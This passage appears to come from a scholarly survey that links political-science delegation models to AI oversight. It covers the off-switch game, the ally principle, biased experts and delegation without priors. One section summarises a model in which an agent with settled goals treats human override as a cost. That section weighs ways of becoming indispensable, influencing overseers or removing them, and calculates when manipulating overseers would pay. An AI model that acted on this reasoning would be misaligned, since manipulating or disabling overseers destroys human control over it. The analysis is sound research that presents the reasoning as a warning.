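The result depends on the human's judgement. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, regardless of U, the robot's expected value from leaving the decision to her is 1.125 − 1.25ε. It does better deciding on its own if she is wrong more than one time in ten. The robot gains less from deferring to her as it becomes more certain about U. If it knows U is 1, it gains nothing by consulting a perfect human and loses 0.05 by consulting one who is wrong one time in twenty.

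A robot can gain by leaving a decision to a human even when their goals differ somewhat. Suppose the robot values the action at U + a, where a is positive, while a perfectly informed human still decides according to U. The robot now gains 1/8 − a/4 by leaving the decision to her, so it does so whenever a is less than 1/2. With a bias this small, the robot gains more from avoiding serious mistakes than it loses when the human occasionally blocks an action it wanted.

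The off-switch game gives an agent a sound reason to defer only if the agent is uncertain about the value of its action and expects the human to know better. Gailmard and Patty's expert, by contrast, knows both the shock and her own ideal point, so she learns nothing useful from limits on her discretion.

### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) focuses on agents whose goals are "settled", meaning that the agent sees no value in human intervention either as evidence about its goal or as a way of catching its mistakes. If the goal takes time and requires the agent to keep running, the possibility of an override makes success less likely. If X* is the expected success without overrides, v is the probability of an override and L is the average loss when one occurs, the agent's expected success is X* − vL.

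If overrides cause a loss on average, the agent does better when v is lower, all else being equal. Clark concedes that this claim is almost true by definition under these conditions. Gallow's objection to reasoning about random goals doesn't apply to it, because the claim holds for each goal separately.

What the agent does about the possibility of an override is a further question. Clark considers four responses: accepting it, becoming indispensable, influencing the people who hold the veto, and removing them or their power to intervene. The net gain from any response other than acceptance is

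R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d).

Here q is the probability that the response works, Δ is the loss it avoids if it works, c is its cost, and p is the probability that it provokes an override that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The average loss from a provoked override is d′, and the expected loss from accepting the veto is d = vL.

For example, let X* be 100, v be 0.1 and L be 80, so that the agent loses 8 by accepting the veto. Suppose that a campaign to influence the overseers reduces the agent's payoff by 1, has an even chance of avoiding a loss of 6, and raises the loss from 8 to 80 if it provokes an override. If the chance of provoking one is 10%, the campaign leaves the agent 5.2 worse off. If the chance is 1%, it leaves the agent 1.28 better off. The loss from being overruled is the same in both cases, so we can't use it alone to predict whether the agent will try to avoid oversight.

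An agent may become indispensable without any hostile act. Once an official has learned her job, the legislature would be worse off taking away her discretion, so she can rely on keeping it. An AI agent that removed humanity altogether would lose the electricity, hardware and maintenance that people supply. But it would lose much less of this support by locking out a few overseers.

Clark argues that an agent that really aims at human welfare can't achieve its goal by destroying humanity, but the goal may still allow it to manipulate the few people who can overrule it. Suppose the agent adds up everyone's welfare and counts the harm of manipulation only for the overseers. Clark derives that this harm deters manipulation only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation would recover.

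With 10,000 overseers and 8 billion people, the threshold is about one millionth. Any manipulation that recovered more than this fraction would be worthwhile despite the harm to the overseers, provided it also outweighed its other downsides. The figure depends on treating the agent's highest possible success as equal to the population's total welfare, which Clark assumes for the calculation without evidence.

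The argument fails if the agent regards manipulation as forbidden, or if everyone is worse off when their overseers lose real control. Clark accepts both exceptions and acknowledges that they cover every developed philosophical theory in which the autonomy of the governed matters. The argument is therefore best read as a warning about how designers specify welfare. It doesn't show that an agent that understands human welfare well would manipulate its overseers.

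Clark's general claim about overrides also doesn't specify how large they are. In the delegation example, the limit of 1 − b reduces an expert's payoff by b², which is negligible when the conflict is small. Clark replies that overseers also intervene for reasons unrelated to an agent's goal, such as legal liability or political pressure, so even a well-meaning agent may face limits that significantly reduce its payoff.

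The delegation example can include such a case. Suppose the legislature mistakes an expert with b = 0 for one with b = 0.25 and limits her to D = 0.75. She would gain 0.03125 by exceeding the limit, and the legislature would gain the same amount. If her ideal point were 0.25, she would gain 0.0625 and the legislature would lose 0.03125. Both experts want more discretion, so the legislature can't use that desire to tell them apart.

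Clark distinguishes trust from capture. An agent earns trust if people who can still overrule it choose not to because they view its conduct accurately. It captures them if it gets the same result by distorting what they know or limiting what they can do. The expert with b = 0 could get wider limits by revealing her aims to the legislature, while the expert with b = 0.25 would have to conceal hers.

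## Would a principal choose an agent that shares its aims?

A legislature can choose who runs the bridge office as well as how much discretion to allow. The power-seeking theorems describe what an agent with some goal will tend to do, but nobody in them picks the agent. Under the ally principle, the legislature should choose the candidate whose ideal point is closest to its own. This is good advice when all candidates are equally informed, but it can fail when they have to learn.

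### When the closest agent is best

When candidates are fully informed and have unlimited discretion, each would implement her own ideal point with certainty. The legislature therefore prefers the candidate whose ideal point is closest to its own, whatever its attitude to risk. Bendor and Meirowitz found that surprisingly few results about delegation depend on risk aversion, although it is a standard assumption in the field.

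A legislature that can limit an expert's discretion still prefers an expert whose aims are closer to its own. In the example with a uniform shock between −1 and 1, the legislature grants discretion D = 1 − b to an expert whose aims differ from its own by b, and expects to lose b − b²/2. The expected loss is zero with a perfect ally, 0.219 at b = 0.25 and 0.375 at b = 0.5. Anesi and Seidmann find the same ranking of experts with a finite number of states.

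These comparisons hold the agent's knowledge constant. Bendor and Meirowitz's theory includes the costs of specialization, but Anesi and Seidmann group it with models that treat an agent's expertise as fixed.

Shared aims are also not enough if the agent has poor judgement. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers an agent with the same payoffs as the principal but possibly different beliefs. The principal does at least as well by delegating as by deciding herself in every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" the agent. This means that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, she expects it to be at least t too.

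Suppose that a legislature and an inspector both want to close a bridge if its chance of failing exceeds 10%, but the inspector overestimates the risk. If the legislature learned that he put the chance above 10%, it would put the chance at only 5%. It would then do better to keep the bridge open than to leave the decision to him. Total trust is a demanding standard because it covers every decision. A principal who delegates only one kind of decision can rely on a weaker form of trust.

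### Allies and neutral agents

Gailmard and Patty's slacker would carry out the legislature's wishes but never learns the job. An ally cares how safe the bridges are and wants the same level of safety as the legislature. The slacker doesn't care, so his failure to learn isn't evidence against the ally principle. Zealots with b = 0 would give the legislature neutral experts, but Gailmard and Patty consider such agreement exceptional, because even the authority to replace officials isn't enough to completely remake an agency whenever the legislature's goals change.

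Their model has only two levels of concern about policy, but the uniform example can include other levels. Suppose that expertise is useful for one period, that novices get no discretion, and that an official's policy loss is k times the distance between the outcome and her ideal point, where k is 0 for a slacker and 1 for a zealot. An official without expertise loses k(1 + b²)/2 on average, and an expert with D = 1 − b loses kb². Expertise is therefore worth k(1 − b²)/2 to her.

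If the effort of learning lowers an official's payoff by 0.4, a lukewarm ally with b = 0 and k = 0.5 won't learn, because expertise is worth only 0.25 to her, but a zealot with b = 0.25 will, because it is worth 0.469 to her. The legislature loses 0.5 with the ally and 0.219 with the zealot, so it should choose the zealot. An official can share the legislature's aims without caring much about them, but the ally principle ranks candidates only by how close their aims are to the legislature's.

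### Does an ally have a weaker reason to learn?

In this example, the ally has the strongest reason to learn among officials who care equally. With k = 1, expertise is worth (1 − b²)/2 to an official, which falls as b rises. At a cost of 0.4, every candidate with b up to about 0.45 becomes an expert, and the legislature does best with the one whose aims are closest to its own.

This is partly because the legislature gives allies more discretion, but the ranking is the same when everybody has equal discretion. If both experts and novices have D = 0.5, expertise is worth 0.375 at b = 0, 0.344 at b = 0.25 and 0.25 at b = 0.5. Ball and Gao report the same pattern in Holmström's setting, where an agent with a smaller bias gains more from learning the state for any fixed interval of permitted decisions.

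The ranking can reverse if the legislature can promise experts more discretion than it would later want to grant. An expert with unlimited discretion loses nothing, so becoming one is worth (1 + b²)/2, which rises with b. Suppose that learning takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.55. An ally gains at most 0.5 from expertise, so she stays a novice and the legislature's loss is 0.5. A candidate with b = 0.32 gains 0.551, so she becomes an expert, and the legislature is better off with her because its loss is 0.32 every time.

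The agent whose aims differ from the legislature's learns because the standard policy suits her less well than it suits the ally, so she gains more by escaping it. The legislature loses nothing extra by holding novices to the standard policy, since it would choose that policy without information.

### When a little bias pays

In Ball and Gao's model, the principal uses a similar disagreement but never observes whether the agent has become an expert. As in Szalay's model, she commits to a set of permitted decisions, and the agent's effort e is the probability that he learns the state.

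If the agent is unbiased, a ban on decisions near the average state also hurts the principal whenever the agent learns nothing. A biased agent who has learned nothing prefers a higher decision than the principal does, so she can ban his preferred decision and leave him one closer to hers.

Ball and Gao prove the advantage by shifting the permitted set. With squared losses, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that the best set for an unbiased agent excludes every decision within h of the average state. An agent with bias b gets the same set moved up by b. Each option is now as far from his ideal as it was for the unbiased agent, so he works just as hard. Two things change for the principal:

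- If he fails, he takes the decision at the lower edge of the gap, which is now h − b below the average state instead of h. Her expected loss falls by 2hb − b².
- If he succeeds, his decision is b higher than before, and her expected loss rises by b².

Weighting these by their probabilities gives a net gain of 2(1 − e)hb − b². With h = 0.1 and e = 0.8, any positive bias below 0.04 helps the principal, and a bias of 0.02 helps her most.

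The theorem requires squared losses, a state distributed symmetrically around its average, and

c′(e₀)/c″(e₀) > 1 − e₀,

where c is the cost of effort and e₀ is the effort an unbiased agent would choose if he could take any decision. The left side measures how strongly effort responds to a proportional increase in its reward, and the right side is the chance of failure. The agent must therefore respond well to incentives and already succeed fairly often. Under this condition the best set for an unbiased agent has a gap, and without a gap the shift brings no gain.

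The advantage of a biased agent is small in Ball and Gao's example, so a principal who takes the closest candidate available gives up very little. The state is uniform between 0 and 1, and the principal's favourite bias never exceeds about 0.045, although delegating to an informed agent is worthwhile for any bias up to 0.5. Near its peak, the gain from choosing the best bias over no bias equals what she would lose to an informed agent with a bias of 0.027. By the formula for Holmström's example, that loss is about 0.0007, compared with the 0.083 she loses by deciding alone.

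### Same aims, different beliefs

The agent in *Optimally Biased Expertise* shares the principal's aims exactly. A president must choose a minister, who will adopt policy L or policy R. One policy is right, and everyone gets 1 if the minister adopts it and 0 otherwise. Candidates differ only in how likely they think R is to be right. Only the minister bears the cost of finding out which policy is right.

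In the paper's introductory example, the minister can learn whether R is right at a fixed cost or learn nothing. Suppose the president thinks R is right with probability 0.8. A candidate for minister who agrees with the president expects to be right 80% of the time without learning, so the answer is worth only 0.2 to him. It is worth 0.5 to a candidate who thinks the odds are even. If learning costs 0.3, only the undecided candidate learns, and the president prefers him.

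In the main model, the minister chooses what kind of information to collect. The effort this takes is proportional to how much he expects the information to reduce his uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely. As a result, he looks harder for evidence about the case he thinks is more likely. An undecided minister learns more, but he guards equally against wrongly choosing R and wrongly rejecting it, while the president worries more about wrongly rejecting it.

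If the president's probability for R is μ, the best minister's probability is

√μ / (√μ + √(1 − μ)).

His odds are the square root of hers. She thinks R is four times as likely as L, so she wants a minister who thinks it is twice as likely. At one level of the learning cost, the paper's formulas give these results:

| Minister's probability for R | Chooses R when R is right | Chooses L when L is right | Success rate the president expects |
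|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98.4% | 56.3% | 90% |
| 0.667 | 95.6% | 78.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The formula for the best minister doesn't include the cost of learning, even though everyone learns less when that cost is higher. If the cost is high enough, the best minister learns nothing and picks R. An undecided minister might still investigate, but would be right only two times in three, while the president expects to be right 80% of the time if R is picked without any investigation, so the extra learning doesn't help her when the minister has the wrong priorities.

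A difference in tastes can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs. A minister who shares the president's beliefs but has a suitable extra preference for L would make the same choices as the minister in the middle row. This requires that the minister otherwise care only about choosing the right policy. With other payoffs, the best difference in tastes may serve the president better than any difference in beliefs.

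Ball and Gao's mechanism depends on banning options, but a ban never helps in this setting when the two parties share their beliefs. There is no safe compromise to remove, and banning R would make the minister wrong whenever R is right. So the two papers reach similar conclusions through different mechanisms, and a principal would need to know how her agents learn before relying on either paper.

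### Can an agent know too much?

Additional knowledge may not be good for the principal when the agent's aims differ from hers, although both papers treat it as good. Xu's *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) studies a principal who designs an algorithm and then either acts on its prediction or leaves the decision to a human agent with private information. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The service automatically accepts reports with high enough scores, and a social worker decides on the rest.

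Suppose that the service wants to investigate whenever the chance of maltreatment exceeds 30%, while the social worker, who has to do the work, investigates only above 50%. An investigation is worth 0.7 to the service if there is maltreatment and −0.3 if there isn't. The algorithm puts the chance at 60%, so both would investigate, and the service expects 0.3. The social worker may know more, and each of his two possible beliefs is equally likely:

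| Chance after the social worker's own information | Service's payoff if he decides | Service's payoff if it decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% either way | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 40% or 80% | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 20% or 100% | 0.35 | 0.3 |

A little knowledge makes the agent a worse delegate, because at 40% he drops a case that the service would pursue. With much better knowledge, he drops only cases that the service would also drop. Xu proves that delegation strictly helps only if the agent's information can lead him to either action and the principal would agree with his choice each time.

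In Xu's model, a principal who can keep the decision never loses from having a better-informed agent, because she can ignore him. Closer alignment never hurts her either, since nobody has to be persuaded to learn. But the result about better information relies on the agent's private signal having only two values. Making such a signal more informative pushes the agent's two possible beliefs further apart. A signal with more values can also split one belief into several, some of which may fall where the principal and agent disagree.

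Anesi and Seidmann call an agent an amateur if he can't distinguish between certain states. They prove that for every intermediate bias, some amateur serves the principal better than a full expert, even when she sets the best limits for each. For example, suppose the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, the principal's ideal decision equals the state, and the agent's is 1.2 higher. The best set of decisions to permit an expert is 0.6, 1.8 and 2.6, which gives the principal an average squared loss of 0.38. If the agent can't tell 0 from 1, she can reduce this loss to 0.29 by permitting only 0.7 and 2.7.

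The amateur, unsure whether the state is 0 or 1, aims for 1.7 and is willing to accept 0.7. An expert who knew that the state was 1 would aim for 2.2 and choose 2.7. This problem disappears if the agent's aims match the principal's exactly. Knowledge and shared aims are therefore complements here, in that the more an agent can learn, the more it may matter that he shares the principal's aims.

### When the principal doesn't know what to expect

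All these calculations use the probabilities of the states, which a legislature may have no basis for estimating in a new field of policy. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) keep Holmström's preferences, with a state between 0 and 1 and a known bias b, but give the principal no distribution over states. She looks for the rule with the smallest expected loss in the worst state.

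If the principal must choose a single permitted set, her best choice is to give the agent either full discretion or none. When the agent's bias b is at most 1/2, she allows every decision from 0 to 1, and her loss can be as large as b². When the bias is larger, she fixes the decision at 1/2, and her loss can be as large as 1/4.

The principal can do better by drawing the permitted set at random. Let b = 1/2, and suppose she fixes the decision at 1/4 with probability 1/3 and otherwise allows any decision from 1/2 to 1. The fixed decision does badly in high states and the range does badly in low ones, so mixing them lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875.

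The best rule always includes the default decision

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and never allows anything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. Above this gap, the agent sometimes gets an interval with randomly drawn ends. At b = 1/2, the default is 0.408 and the gap runs to 0.592. In the lowest state the agent wants 0.5, which is equally far from both, so he accepts the default. The gap resembles Szalay's but has a different purpose. It stops the agent from drifting upwards in low states, and doesn't encourage him to learn, because he already knows the state.

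The worst expected loss under this rule is a₀², which is 0.059 at b = 0.25, 0.166 at b = 0.5 and 0.232 at b = 0.75. It always rises with b, so the ally principle holds despite the principal's ignorance about the state. He et al. show that the same rule remains best if she knows only an upper limit on an agent's bias. If she judged candidates by their worst expected loss, she would then choose the one with the lowest limit. The model leaves out any effort or expense of acquiring information, so it doesn't show whether such a principal should accept some bias to get a better-informed agent.

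### What does a taste for discretion reveal?

In Gailmard and Patty's model, only a zealot gives up pay for discretion, and discretion can motivate her to learn. A candidate's desire for discretion is therefore valuable evidence for a principal choosing among candidates, even if most of them are slackers.

The power-seeking theorems make an agent's preference for more options much weaker evidence that it shares the principal's aims, because they lead us to expect that preference from agents with very different goals. If 95% of agents that share the principal's aims and 95% of those that don't would choose the larger option set, seeing an agent choose it doesn't change the probability that it shares those aims. Under Tarsney's interiority condition, the choice shows only that the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.

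When the legislature identifies a zealot, it also rules out indifference. This is informative if most of its candidates are indifferent to policy, but it adds no information in Tarsney's model, which gives indifferent agents probability zero from the start. In both cases, the preference alone is not enough to predict what the agent would do with its options.

The principal can learn more from the strength of the preference, but what it indicates depends on how much discretion experts are offered. In the uniform example, suppose that all candidates care equally about policy and that novices get no discretion. If experts get D = 1 − b, only a candidate with b below about 0.14 would accept a learning cost of 0.49. If experts get unlimited discretion, only a candidate with b above about 0.45 would accept a cost of 0.6. Willingness to accept a high learning cost therefore suggests that a candidate's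 aims are close to the principal's under the first offer and far from them under the second. Even this inference fails if candidates may care about policy to different degrees, since an official with b = 0.5 who cares twice as much would also accept the first offer at a cost of 0.49.
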